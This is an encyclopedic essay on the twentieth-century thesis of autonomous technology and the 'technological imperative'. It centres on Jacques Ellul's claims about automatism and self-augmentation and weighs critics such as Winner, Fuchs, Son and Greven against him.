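# Autonomous Technology and the Technological Imperative in Twentieth-Century Critique

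## What "autonomous technology" means

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops and shapes society without effective human direction. Poets and novelists explored it throughout the nineteenth century. Between the 1930s and the 1980s it became a thesis in social theory, when several writers argued that modern societies no longer really choose their technologies. The best known are the French law professor and lay theologian Jacques Ellul, the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford, the German sociologist Helmut Schelsky, and Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who settled in the United States. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas disputed part of the claim. These writers' views differ a good deal. The American political theorist Langdon Winner later tried to clarify the debate in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), where he used the phrase only as a general label for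 any view that technology has somehow slipped out of human control.

"Autonomous" comes from moral and political thought. For Immanuel Kant, the will is autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself. To call technology autonomous is therefore to say that no outside law governs it, including human will, which one would expect to do so. Ellul accepted that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

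### The tool view and its critics

Most people assume that technology is a neutral tool. In this view, people decide what they want, choose a suitable device, and take the credit or blame for the result. Winner breaks the view into three propositions: people know best what they have made, they have firm control over it, and it is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how they use it.

The critics doubted that all of this was true of power grids, weapons programmes and large administrations, even if it is plausible for a hammer. On knowledge, Winner points out that each specialist understands a fragment and almost nobody understands the whole, which is why most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down. Control is in doubt because large systems seem to expand by their own momentum, and engineers have had to build a further layer of technology to coordinate the networks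 they already run. Winner also questions neutrality, asking who would call the technologies of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

Some of these doubts are stronger than others. A factory owner can direct machines that she could not repair, so widespread ignorance does not by itself show a loss of control. The point about neutrality is harder to answer, because a means that makes some ends easy to achieve and others nearly unattainable influences the choice between them before anyone begins to deliberate.

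Other writers distrusted the idea of autonomous technology. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the notion that machines might develop a will and make servants of their makers. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms economy, thought the idea politically disabling because it drew attention away from the officials who ordered the weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. The idea can be used as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, warned the Nuremberg court about "unleashed technology" and later partly blamed technology for the extent of the regime's crimes. Winner rejects Speer's excuse and grants that Melman and Kateb have a case. He defends the idea only as a way to raise questions that ordinary discussion of politics and machines tends to miss.

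### How the idea took hold

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) supplied much of the groundwork. He used "rationalization" to mean the process in which calculation, written rules and trained officials replace custom and personal loyalty, in law and administration as much as in business. He compared bureaucracy's advantage over older forms of organization to the machine's advantage over handwork, and expected bureaucracy to be very hard to remove once in place. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) took a similar approach to factory work. He split a job into separate motions, timed them with a stopwatch and built the quickest ones into a standard procedure for every worker, under the slogan "the one best way". If measurement can find one best way, the foreman and the worker have nothing left to argue about. *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st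 Century* (Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham, 2013) uses the same slogan to describe how, for Ellul, technical choice becomes automatic.

Two world wars and the atomic bomb then shifted the worry from offices and factories to survival. Ellul wrote his main book, *La Technique*, in the first years of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Matlack (2014) suggests in *Confronting the Technological Society* that this helps explain its gloom. Its subject was technique, Ellul's word for all rationally developed methods aimed at efficiency, in every field and not only in machinery. The book appeared in 1954 and made little impression in France, where Sartre and Camus dominated intellectual life. Carl Mitcham, in his chapter of the volume by Jerónimo and colleagues, counts ten reviews, most of them in French Protestant intellectual periodicals.

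The book's fortunes changed in March 1962, when the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, for a week to discuss technology and its significance for human affairs. Ellul did not attend but sent a long paper, which argued that people may still govern individual technologies but that technique as a whole has outgrown their control. As Matlack recounts, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but thought Ellul had made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found the concept of technique too broad. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt blamed Ellul's pessimism on a diet of printed paper. The novelist Aldous Huxley, who also attended, had already recommended the book to John Wilkinson, who translated it. In 1964 the prestigious New York publisher Alfred Knopf released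 the translation as *The Technological Society*, with a foreword by the sociologist Robert K. Merton.

Ellul's book became a lasting success in English. Mitcham attributes this partly to luck, because two groups of American readers happened to want such a book: Christian social critics involved in the civil rights struggle, and political writers who had lost faith in their country's special virtue. A revived environmental movement also helped, since Ellul had described technology as an artificial milieu that replaces the natural one. Mitcham adds that these readers set technology against nature more sharply than Ellul's text fully justifies. The book's popularity in America is therefore poor evidence that Americans had accepted its argument.

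By the late 1960s the question was common. In *Technology and Morals*, a NASA-supported working paper, the Berkeley researcher Ida Hoos (1968) treated "can we control technology?" as an old question that had grown more urgent. Winner was a student at Berkeley, and he traces his interest in the subject to December 1964, when he heard a speaker tell protesting students to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine and make it stop. His 1977 book was the first thorough attempt to identify what the various complaints about technology had in common and which of them were sound.

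### Three claims that people confuse

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology is the main cause of a society's form. The strong version that Winner sets out combines the hypotheses that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns and that technical change is the single most important source of social change. Few writers have gone that far, although the anthropologist Leslie White did. The usual objection is that climate, religion, markets and political institutions also shape both a society and its technology, so nobody can show which cause matters most.

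The claim that nobody steers technology is about direction, and it can be true even if technology is only one cause among many. Winner describes a drift in which the unplanned effects of each innovation add to those of the last. He argues that people accept this because they expect the surprises to be good on the whole and call the result progress. The claim that societies have no real choice is separate, because it concerns the options open to a society, whether or not anyone is in charge.

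These can hold separately, as a few cases show. A king who builds railways to bind his provinces together is steering technology, even if the railways then transform the kingdom just as a determinist would predict. It is also possible that nobody is steering but somebody could. Ellul, in *The Technological System* (1977), ridiculed the hope that "it suffices to take hold of controls that no one is holding". People who hold this hope agree with Ellul that nobody is at the controls, but disagree with him about whether anyone could simply take them.

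People can also lack a choice about technology while deliberately directing it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Winner quotes, observed that science and technology gave a strong advantage to the nations that pursued them, so other nations had to take them up whatever their own traditions. A minister in one of these other nations may fully understand the decision and approve it, yet have no acceptable alternative. Heisenberg then said that the process had passed beyond any human control, which does not follow from what he had just described. Reference works often run separate claims together in the same way. The Wikipedia article *Technological determinism* defines its subject as a belief about the causes of social change and then adds that innovation follows an inevitable course, which is a separate belief.

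### Three senses of "technological imperative"

A technological imperative is a demand that people attribute to technology itself. The phrase has at least three senses, and an argument that shifts between them can seem much stronger than it is.

In its most familiar sense, the technological imperative is both a prediction and a norm: whatever can be done will be done, or should be done. Hasan Ozbekhan, a planning specialist, expressed the norm in the title of a 1967 paper for the System Development Corporation in California, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. The title reverses the old ethical maxim that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the reversed form, feasibility alone creates the duty. As a remedy, Ozbekhan proposed a kind of planning in which people settle their norms first and then ask what is feasible in light of them.

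The economist Victor Fuchs (1968) named the idea in *The Growing Demand for Medical Care*, while trying to explain why American spending on medical care had grown by about 8 per cent a year since 1947. Higher prices, a larger population and rising incomes accounted for most of the growth, but they left one percentage point a year unexplained in the decade after 1957. Fuchs looked for the cause in the physician, who decides much of what the patient buys. He wrote that the physician's approach is dominated by "what may be called a 'technologic imperative'", meaning that the physician should give the best care that is technically possible, with the state of the art as the only recognized limit. By 1977 the medical sociologist David Mechanic, in *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy*, was using the phrase as a settled description of how physicians are trained.

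In Fuchs, the imperative has ordinary causes. Medical training instils it, and the fear of malpractice suits and of seeming out of date reinforces it. It also has exceptions. Dentists, according to Fuchs, often explain several treatments to a patient, with their prices, and let the patient choose. Car makers do not build the best car that engineers could design, because a firm that ignored cost would soon go out of business. The nearest parallel Fuchs could find was a nation in total war, which subordinates everything to a single goal. Technical considerations can settle a question on their own only where people have stopped weighing one goal against another.

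Winner uses "technological imperative" in another sense, to mean that an adopted technology works only if people supply further conditions. He insists that no occult force is involved. Cars are of little use without fuel, repair shops and roads. A society that relies on electricity for the basic activities of life must keep building power stations to meet the need. This imperative is conditional, since it binds only those who have adopted the technology and want to keep it. It therefore does not support the claim that people must adopt whatever becomes possible.

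In the remaining sense, used in the study of organizations, a production technology dictates the form of the organization that runs it, including its levels of management and how closely it plans. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that modern industry requires specialization, heavy capital, complex organization and long-range planning, and the British sociologist Joan Woodward looked for a link between technology and organization in manufacturing firms. Evidence that cars require roads has no bearing on this sense, since several quite different kinds of organization might build and maintain the roads.

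### Five explanations of lost choice

The critics offered five explanations of how a society might come to have no choice over a technology, and they often relied on more than one at a time.

1. Efficiency leaves one option. A driver who cares only about arriving early has nothing to decide once the map shows the fastest road.
2. Adopted systems have further requirements. A family that keeps its food in a freezer can no longer do without electricity overnight.
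3. Rivals punish refusal. A café owner who dislikes card payments accepts them anyway, because the customers would otherwise go next door.
4. People reshape their ends to fit their means. A school brings in standardized tests to find out how well its pupils are learning, and after some years a good score is what the teachers mean by learning. (Matlack uses school testing to illustrate Ellul's thought.)
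5. Choice exists but is concealed. A council announces that the traffic figures require a bypass, when the figures require it only if faster journeys matter more than the houses in the way.

Each explanation is open to a different objection. The argument from efficiency fails wherever people still care about several things at once, as Fuchs's dentists and their patients do. The argument from further requirements depends on the harm done by giving a system up, which may be ruinous for an electricity grid and trivial for a kitchen gadget. Rivalry compels only as long as the rivals cannot agree to hold back. It also does not always lead to more technology, since competition kept the engineers in check among Fuchs's car makers. If people have reshaped their ends, there should be a record of what they wanted before, and a critic has to show that they did not change their minds for good reasons.

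Concealed choice differs from the other accounts because in it, nobody has lost the ability to choose. Melman's remark about captives fits this account. If he is right, the constraint should weaken once the public learns who made the decision and what the alternatives were. The café owner, by contrast, can understand his position perfectly and still have to take the cards.

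## Ellul on technique and choice by efficiency alone

Ellul gave the most extreme version of the argument that efficiency leaves a society only one option. In *The Technological Society* he maintained that an engineer, an official or a surgeon who adopts the best available method has not really chosen it, because measurement had already determined the choice. Whether he was right depends on what he meant by technique and efficiency. He defined technique at length, but the philosopher Wha-Chul Son (2013) observes in *Are we still pursuing efficiency?* that Ellul repeatedly stressed the importance of efficiency without elaborating the concept.

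### What technique covers

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", and he applies this definition to everything people do. He qualifies "absolute" with "for a given stage of development", so a method is absolutely efficient if nothing else available at the time does better, and it may be surpassed within a few years. In *Technique and Control*, the sociologist Frank Elwell (2026) notes that the French word translates badly and confused English readers. He explains it as the whole range of standardized procedures for reaching goals, including machines, bureaucracies and the habits of mind that go with them.

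Ellul says little about machines because he thought his readers already knew enough about them. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of Elwell's book, describes the three areas beyond machinery in which he saw technique expanding. Economic technique organizes production and consumption. The technique of organization applies to governments, courts and armies as well as to firms, and Ellul remarks that an army's power depends at least as much on logistics as on weapons. Human technique includes medicine, propaganda, advertising and teaching, and its object is the individual.

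Ellul groups such different activities together because the people in them follow the same procedure. A technician analyses the problem, considers the available means, estimates each one's chance of success and its cost to the organization, and recommends the best one to a superior. An engineer choosing between two pumps follows this procedure, as does a ministry that tries out two posters and prints the one that attracts more recruits, or a hospital that compares two treatments and adopts the one with the better survival rate.

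For Ellul, technique in the modern sense begins when reason intervenes. People experiment, which multiplies the possible means, and then they compare the results and discard what does less well. "Thus the multiplicity of means is reduced to one: the most efficient." A potter who works exactly as her father did has a method, but it is not technique in this sense because she has never compared it with another.

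Gerard Piel complained in 1962 that Ellul's concept of technique was too broad, and later readers have agreed. The sociologist George Ritzer, who studied how the methods of fast-food restaurants spread to other parts of life, compares Ellul with Weber. Weber distinguished between kinds of rationality and mainly criticized the kind found in formal organizations, whereas Ellul condemns every modern technique. Ritzer asks whether a technique he devised for his own needs would deserve the same criticism as one developed by McDonald's.

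Ellul's broad concept of technique brings out a real likeness between the poster and the pump, but it also makes his argument harder to defend. His claims about how methods are selected have to hold in schools and hospitals, where people disagree about what a good result is, as well as in pumping stations.

### Techniques in earlier societies

In Ellul's account, earlier peoples had techniques but confined them to certain areas of life, such as production and war, and even there other considerations influenced their choices. Medieval Christians judged a technique by religious criteria. Guilds forbade their members to use some available innovations, and most people preferred consuming less to working harder. Tools changed slowly, so a community had time to adapt a new one to its needs or reject it. Ellul found the same indifference to efficiency in books. Writers of legal treatises from the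 sixteenth to the eighteenth century strayed into alchemy, history or medicine and did not look for the best way to set out a subject.

One of Ellul's examples is the sixteenth-century sword, which had nine forms. If swordsmiths had cared only about efficiency, the weaker designs would probably have disappeared, but taste, morality and custom also influenced what they made. Modern equipment is varied too. Ellul counted five broad categories of French military aircraft, with thirteen subtypes, but he saw this as a different sort of variety because each type is meant to be the best at a special task.

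In the early machine age, manufacturers still put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines and iron bulls' heads on tractors. Ellul regarded these decorations as leftovers. He thought the same of the moral language about liberty and justice that accompanied new political and economic techniques. People abandoned this language once it stood in the way of progress.

In earlier societies people could also withdraw from a technique. Central governments had limited reach, so someone could often avoid taxes or military service by moving to the countryside. A person or small group could refuse a new tool and still live a productive life. This freedom is separate from the influence of taste, since a villager who had no say in which plough her neighbours used might still decline to use it herself.

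Ellul thought that human beings characteristically obey "a multiplicity of motives and not reason alone", and that the nineteenth century had violated this trait. His view is close to Weber's account of rationalization, and Elwell considers Ellul's theory an independent version of that account.

The contrast is probably overdrawn. Ritzer objects to a history that begins with societies almost free of technique and ends with nothing else, and he doubts that human life is possible at either extreme. Son mentions that buyers of electronic products still care about design and colour, which suggests that taste has not disappeared. Nor does the variety of motives in a traditional society show that its members were free. A weaver whose guild forbade a new loom had no more choice than a factory hand whose employer required one. Ellul can fairly claim that considerations other than efficiency once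 carried more weight, but this leaves open who decided how much they mattered.

### The argument for automatism

Automatism is Ellul's name for the process by which, as he sees it, the most efficient method selects itself. His argument has four steps.

1. People can measure the results of competing methods.
2. The measurements show that one method is the most efficient.
3. Nobody can reasonably prefer a less efficient method.
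4. The person who adopts the most efficient method therefore does not choose it.

Ellul compares choosing between two technical methods to comparing four and three. Four is greater whatever anyone would like, and the results of the better method are likewise calculated and indisputable, so he sees no choice to make. He writes that "the human being is no longer in any sense the agent of choice." In his view, the person in charge is only a device for recording the results that the various techniques produce, and a machine could make the same selection.

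His other example is a surgical operation that was once impossible and is now feasible. He says such an operation is not an object of choice; it simply is. This is a weak example, because a feasible operation is not always better than doing nothing. An operation might kill one patient in twenty on the table and give the others ten more years, when an untreated patient can expect four. On average it adds more than five years, but a patient whose daughter is to marry next month might still decline or postpone it without misreading the figures. Ellul may have meant only that patients cannot return to a time when the operation did not exist. That is true, but the new operation gives them a choice that earlier patients did not have.

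Ellul often writes as if technique itself made the choices. Ritzer calls this almost the definition of reification, the error of treating something people have made as if it could act by itself. This is a fair criticism of Ellul's prose, but it doesn't refute his argument, because one could say instead that everyone who applies the same test to the same figures will get the same answer, so it makes no difference who applies it.

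An official who must award every contract to the lowest bidder decides nothing, and a machine could replace her. Ellul's argument describes her position very well, but it leaves out the person who decided that price alone would count.

### Two methods and a missing number

Suppose a factory can do the same work in two ways. Method A costs 100 units a year and causes 4 injuries, while method B costs 120 and causes 1. Everyone accepts these figures. Switching from A to B prevents 3 injuries for 20 more units, or about 6.7 units per injury. B is therefore better only if avoiding an injury is worth more than that.

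If avoiding one injury is worth *w*, the full cost of A is 100 + 4*w* and the full cost of B is 120 + *w*, so B is cheaper when *w* is greater than 20/3. The factory's records contain every number in this calculation except *w*.

Ellul's comparison with three and four fails here because each method has both a cost and a count of injuries. Of two different numbers, one is always greater, but two pairs of numbers may have no such order. If one method were both cheaper and safer, it would rank first at any positive value of *w*, and Ellul would be right that no sensible manager could refuse it. When the cheaper method is also more dangerous, arithmetic alone cannot rank the two. Two further methods, C and D, illustrate what measurement can and cannot settle.

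| Method | Yearly cost | Injuries a year | Best if avoiding an injury is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | less than 4 units |
| C | 108 | 2 | between 4 and 12 units |
| B | 120 | 1 | more than 12 units |
| D | 125 | 3 | never the best |

Measurement eliminates D, because B is both cheaper and safer. It leaves three methods standing, each of which is the most efficient for someone with the corresponding view of what an injury matters. (The threshold of 6.7 between A and B no longer decides anything, since C beats them both at that value.)

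An economist might answer that *w* can be measured by the compensation the firm pays for an injury. If that is 3 units, A is the best method. But the injured worker may lose much more than the injury costs the firm. One could instead ask the workers how much extra pay they would want for the additional risk. That would measure something real, but before calculating, the manager would still have to decide whose losses count, and so whether to use the workers' answer or the firm's accounts.

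Son quotes Stanley Carpenter, who wrote in 1983 that every calculation of efficiency involves drawing boundaries, "a deliberate focusing on some properties and the ignoring of others". Legislators sometimes draw these boundaries in public. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, discuss the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States Congress first passed in 1957 and which caps the liability of nuclear plant operators for an accident. Without the cap, they write, full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. Anyone who compares power stations by what they cost their owners is therefore relying on a political decision about who bears the risk.

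Earlier decisions can also affect a comparison that seems purely technical. Hanks and Hanks point out that once people live in scattered single-family houses, far from shops and workplaces, some forms of transport become rational and others, such as subways, do not. A planner who finds that cars are more efficient in such a suburb may have measured correctly, but the result still depends on how people built the suburb. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whom Son cites, goes further, saying that "success explains efficiency" and not the other way round. In his view, devices survive through contingent circumstances, and people call them efficient afterwards. This is too strong as a general rule, since it would give method D as good a chance as B, but it is more plausible for the choice between A, B and C.

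Son also cites Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle. In Son's summary, the model with a huge front wheel lost because the social group that prevailed wanted safety more than speed, not because the design was inefficient. The choice between the two designs resembles the one between methods A and B, with speed in place of low cost.

German critics drew a similar objection from engineering. In *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, the political scientist Michael Greven (1987) was answering Schelsky, who had applied the idea of "one best way" to politics. Greven relies on Hans Lenk and Günter Ropohl to argue that even the simplest technical problems have several solutions, and that this is even truer of complex ones. He adds that social scientists often project an economic calculation into technology without noticing it, and so mistake the most profitable solution under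 existing conditions for the technically best one.

Greven grants that efficiency provides a common measure for comparing technical solutions, for instance by the energy they require. He thinks this measure is missing only when people argue about social and individual values. This concedes too much to Ellul, because methods A and B are both technical solutions to a problem in a factory, and they already lack a common measure.

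Ellul would have agreed with Greven that the profitable method and the efficient one can differ. He argued, as Elwell explains, that capitalism often holds technique back. Firms need time to pay off their old machines before they buy better ones, and they use patents to protect a less effective product. Ellul expected automatism to crush capitalism eventually, much as Marx had predicted, because "everything can be called into question (God first of all), except technical progress", but capitalism still exists more than seventy years later.

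The firm that keeps its old machines poses another problem for Ellul. Its accountants have compared the costs and chosen the cheaper course. If they are choosing by efficiency, then capitalism does not hold automatism back at all. Otherwise, people in modern economies regularly choose their methods on other grounds, and the most efficient method is not selected automatically.

### Ellul's reply

Ellul anticipates part of the objection. He grants that people sometimes appear to choose when they give up a method that has proved excellent from one point of view. But they do so, he says, only because they have analysed the results and found the method less efficient "from another point of view". He cites owners of large industrial plants who concentrated production as far as they could and then tried to break the plants up, and firms that gave up very high output for steadier output. In both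 cases, he thinks, people were still only improving the method.

This is partly right. Disputes that seem to set efficiency against some higher value are often between a narrow calculation of efficiency and a wider one. A manager who slows down an assembly line because tired workers spoil too many parts is still acting for the sake of production. Ellul himself wrote that a machine's true efficiency depends on how well it is adapted to its environment as well as on its performance on a test bench.

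Ellul does not explain what makes people move from one point of view to another. A factory that changes from method A to method B becomes more efficient from the point of view of safety, and if it later changes back, it becomes more efficient from the point of view of cost. Each point of view has its own best method, so somebody has to decide which point of view to take. Automatism was supposed to have eliminated that kind of decision.

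Ellul could reply that every consideration is a matter of efficiency. Safe working conditions are an efficient way of preserving labour, and a pleasing colour is an efficient way of selling telephones. But this reply makes his claim true by definition. If "efficient" means "best by whatever standard people apply", then the claim that people adopt the most efficient method means only that they adopt the one they judge best, which people who choose freely also do.

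The wide reading of efficiency also removes Ellul's contrast with the past. On that reading, a smith who decorated a hilt to please a customer was using an efficient way of pleasing customers. The nine forms of the sword would then be solutions to nine different problems, like the thirteen subtypes of aircraft. Ellul needs a narrow sense of efficiency to show that the sixteenth century was different and a wide one to show that the twentieth century has no exceptions, but he cannot consistently use both.

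Son avoids this difficulty by reading Ellul as describing a society in which people justify everything in the name of efficiency, whether or not it is efficient. The word's vagueness is then part of what Ellul diagnoses, since a planner can call both a nuclear power station and a regional solar scheme efficient by choosing where to draw the system's boundaries. Hanks and Hanks similarly take Ellul to mean that efficiency is the central value by which people organize and justify techniques. On their reading, he need not deny that technological societies also produce failures such as the Betamax video recorder.

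This makes the claim more believable, but it gives up automatism. If the planner can defend either power scheme as efficient, then efficiency has not determined which one to build. She made the choice herself and concealed it by calling it efficient. Son thinks that people remain unfree because they have to justify every choice as efficient. That may well be a burden, especially for those who want to save a building because it is beautiful. But it restricts only the reasons people can give in public, which is a much weaker constraint than having a single option.

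Son also relies on Ellul's statement that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a technical action. He concludes that nobody can calculate a technology's long-term efficiency, and he uses this against reformers who hope to replace narrow efficiency calculations with better ones. The conclusion counts just as much against automatism, which requires results that are measured and beyond dispute. Ellul could reply that people compare only the results they can foresee, but then the outcome of the comparison depends partly on what they leave out.

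A better version of Ellul's claim rests on what people leave out of their calculations. In a passage on the analysis of public opinion, quoted by Ritzer, Ellul writes: "Whatever cannot be expressed numerically is to be eliminated from the ensemble". If a factory keeps no record of injuries, its managers will find that method A is the cheapest. They have in effect set *w* at zero, possibly without intending to, and may sincerely believe that the figures left them no alternative. Evidence could support or refute this claim about how institutions behave. It is weaker than automatism, because a manager who starts recording injuries may decide differently.

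## Ellul on self-augmentation and the autonomy of technique

Automatism, Ellul's claim that the most efficient method selects itself, assumes that people already have several methods to compare. He explains where those methods come from with self-augmentation, the claim that technique grows from its own earlier results without anyone deciding that it should. If both claims are right, a society controls neither which methods become available nor which of them it adopts.

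### How technique grows

Ellul held that most technical progress consists of small improvements by anonymous people. A mechanic changes the shape of a valve, or a nurse finds a quicker way to sterilize instruments. Neither intends to transform society, but nearly everyone in a modern economy is looking for such improvements, and they accumulate. Ellul thought that the outstanding inventor mattered less and less, because earlier work usually shows the next person what to try.

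Results in one field become useful in others. The internal combustion engine, one of Ellul's examples, contributed to the car, the aeroplane and the submarine. Techniques also cause problems that require more techniques. Hanks and Hanks recount how acid rain caused by power station emissions led to smokestack scrubbers and a system of emissions trading.

Ellul illustrates the process with the British textile industry. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 allowed weavers to work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, removed the shortage, and soon there was more yarn than the weavers could use. Edmund Cartwright's power loom of the 1780s dealt with the surplus. The new machines required large buildings and engines, which required capital, and the workers needed housing, so the process extended to finance and town planning.

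Nobody planned this sequence, but each step depended on somebody wanting to sell more cloth. In a town whose guild limited output, weavers who ran out of yarn could have stopped for the day. A shortage caused by one technique leads to another technique only if people have a reason to end the shortage, and here the main reason was profit.

Ellul summed up the growth of technique in two laws. The first is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. Better devices may still replace older ones, and techniques may be lost when a civilization collapses. The second law is that progress tends to be geometric, multiplying the total by the same factor each year, rather than arithmetic, adding the same amount each year.

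The second law relies on the idea that techniques combine. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the possible combinations grow faster than the number of techniques. Most of these pairs are useless and somebody has to find the useful ones, so whether growth stays geometric depends on how much work the search takes.

### The growth law and the cost of research

Ellul gave no unit for technical progress, so anyone testing his second law has to supply one. Computer chips are a favourable case for him. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is geometric growth of about 35 per cent a year.

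The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research this growth took. They divided the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of "effective researchers", and defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by that number. By 2014, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. They also found declines in agriculture and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

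Their definition can be rearranged as

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

When productivity falls, the growth rate stays constant only if the number of researchers rises. If chip makers had kept research at its 1971 level, and each gain in density had made the next one harder by the amount these figures imply, growth would have slowed from 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent by 2014. Chips would have become roughly a thousand times as dense by then, whereas doubling every two years makes them roughly three million times as dense.

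The chip industry therefore fits the second law but not the idea that technique grows by itself. Earlier results did not make the next doubling cheaper, and managers had to approve ever larger research budgets. From the 1990s the firms published joint roadmaps with targets for future chips. Ellul could answer that no firm was free to cut its research, because its competitors would have overtaken it. That may be true, but it attributes the growth to rivalry rather than to anything internal to technique.

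A newer study gives Ellul some support. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. If each patent counts as a new technique, researchers have become more productive. But patents are a doubtful measure because firms also file them to keep competitors out, while the chip figures at least measure a physical result. Neither trend will necessarily continue, especially if AI systems take over part of the research.

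### Linked techniques

Ellul also argued that techniques are necessarily linked, because few of them work well alone. A factory that mass-produces goods needs a way to sell them in large quantities, which leads to advertising, consumer credit and market statistics. Winner later developed a more careful version of this argument, about the conditions a technology requires once it is adopted.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul concludes from these links that it makes no sense to judge technologies one at a time. People discuss whether television or the computer is good or bad as if they could still decide what it will be for. In his view, a new device comes "just in time" to fill a gap in the existing arrangements, and the gap determines its use. He grants that a computer could promote individual freedom if it appeared in a desert, at the beginning of a society, but it arrived in centralized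 states whose technicians already held power.

This is a good argument against predicting a device's effects from its design alone. But Ellul goes too far when he says that people have hardly any choice about how to fill the gap. A firm that opens a factory far from any town has to get its workers there, but it can run buses or build houses.

### What "autonomous" means

When Ellul calls technique autonomous, he means that nothing outside it determines the direction in which it develops. Money, governments and moral principles may help or hinder this development, but new techniques arise from existing ones and from the problems those have caused.

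Critics took Ellul to mean that technique depends on nothing, but he protested that he had never said so. He compares technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes but is still in a different position from a colony. He accepts that research stops when funds run out and that a government can halt technical progress. He also does not think that each invention is inevitable. Hanks and Hanks point out that the personal computer revolution did not have to centre on San Jose, California. On their reading, such accidents occur within a larger tendency.

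#### Economics

Ellul acknowledges that economic growth and technical progress influence each other, but he insists that the economy never determines technical progress. He notes that in 1967 American exports rose by 4 per cent on average, while computer exports rose by 58 per cent. These figures show that advanced products sold well, but not whether the engineers or the customers decided what the products would be.

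Elwell thinks Ellul underrates the role of business and government, and gives the computer as an example. The Allied armies' need for accurate ballistic calculations for their artillery in the Second World War led to the early electronic computer ENIAC, and the US Department of Defense later paid for the network from which the internet developed. Ellul could reply that earlier guns created the need for such calculations, but they did not create the aim of winning the war, and without that aim there would have been much less reason to build the computer.

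The French economist Benjamin Coriat argued that capitalists decide which technologies to use and adopt only those that increase their profits. Ellul disagreed, because he saw technology having the same effects under communism. This is a reasonable answer to someone who blames private profit alone, but it does not show that technique was autonomous in the Soviet Union, where planners had their own goals for technology, such as producing steel and missiles.

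#### Politics and morality

In 1968, according to Ellul, Peru asked Soviet experts about the large copper deposits at Cuajone. They reported that only the United States had the technology to mine them properly and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans. Ellul considers this stunning proof that politics depends on technology. The episode does show that Soviet engineers could put competence before ideology. But the Peruvian government, which had expropriated an American oil company, hesitated over the contract. The experts had told it the consequences of refusing American help, but it still had to decide whether to accept them.

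Ellul adds that when politicians overrule technical considerations, the result is generally disastrous. He lists failures as evidence, including the troubles of the French atomic energy commission. But he does not also search for political decisions that turned out well, so the list cannot establish what generally happens.

Autonomy from morality means that technicians do not accept a moral objection as a reason to stop. Ellul quotes the Soviet space official L. Sedov, who said in 1963 that no force could halt space research. But Ellul also mentions the scientists around the biologist Paul Berg, who in 1974 called for a halt to research in their own field. Sedov's attitude may have been more common, but the biologists show that people with technical training can be willing to stop.

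### Technique as a system

By 1977 Ellul thought his earlier phrase, "the technological society", no longer went far enough, because technique had become a system, a set of parts so closely related that a change in one affects the others. (The English translation mostly uses "technology" where Ellul means technique, a confusion he criticizes in the book.) The parts are themselves large systems, such as railways, telephones, air traffic, electricity supply and military defence. They developed step by step, without a long-term plan.

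Before computers, people could coordinate these systems only through institutions such as committees and ministries, which Ellul considered too slow and rigid. Computers let the parts adjust to one another by exchanging information. For example, an airport can follow each aircraft through many control centres, and one machine can pay the staff of every ministry. Ellul had little interest in the single computer and dismissed talk of thinking machines. He was concerned with the whole ensemble of connected computers, which he compared, with reservations, to a nervous system.

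This was an impressive forecast. In January 1983, six years after the book appeared in French, the American military network adopted the common protocol that allows different computer networks to communicate. Elwell dates the official beginning of the internet to that change. But the government sponsored the network for a purpose, so its history supports Ellul's claims about connection better than his claims about autonomy.

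Ellul is less clear about what the connected system would do to political power. He writes that the computer will not decentralize anything and will strengthen the trend toward centralization. Some pages later he says that regional administration suits technological growth better than "authoritarian centralism", and that computers supply the necessary flexibility. If both outcomes serve the system, neither could count as evidence against his account of it.

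### The absence of feedback

In Ellul's view, the technological system has no feedback. Feedback corrects a problem at its source, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature by controlling the boiler. When the technological system causes harm, people leave the cause alone and add something to compensate, such as a social service for workers whose skills have become useless. Ellul grants that technical means can probably deal with many separate problems, including pollution, but denies that they can deal with the loss of spontaneity or the growing complexity of the whole system.

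Technique does not correct the harm it causes, partly because much of that harm occurs outside technique and is hard to measure. Only human beings can notice the harm and change the process that causes it. Correction would therefore have to come from outside the system, and a system that accepted it would no longer be autonomous.

Ellul's examples of missing feedback can be checked. He says that France had built the same disastrous kind of housing for twenty years because it could not go back to the beginning. In March 1973, however, the minister Olivier Guichard had issued a circular to stop the building of large housing estates. It came late, and work already under way continued, but it acted on the source of the problem. Ellul also quotes the environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, who wrote that anyone who fights malaria with DDT must keep using it year after year. The United States banned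 nearly all uses of the pesticide in 1972.

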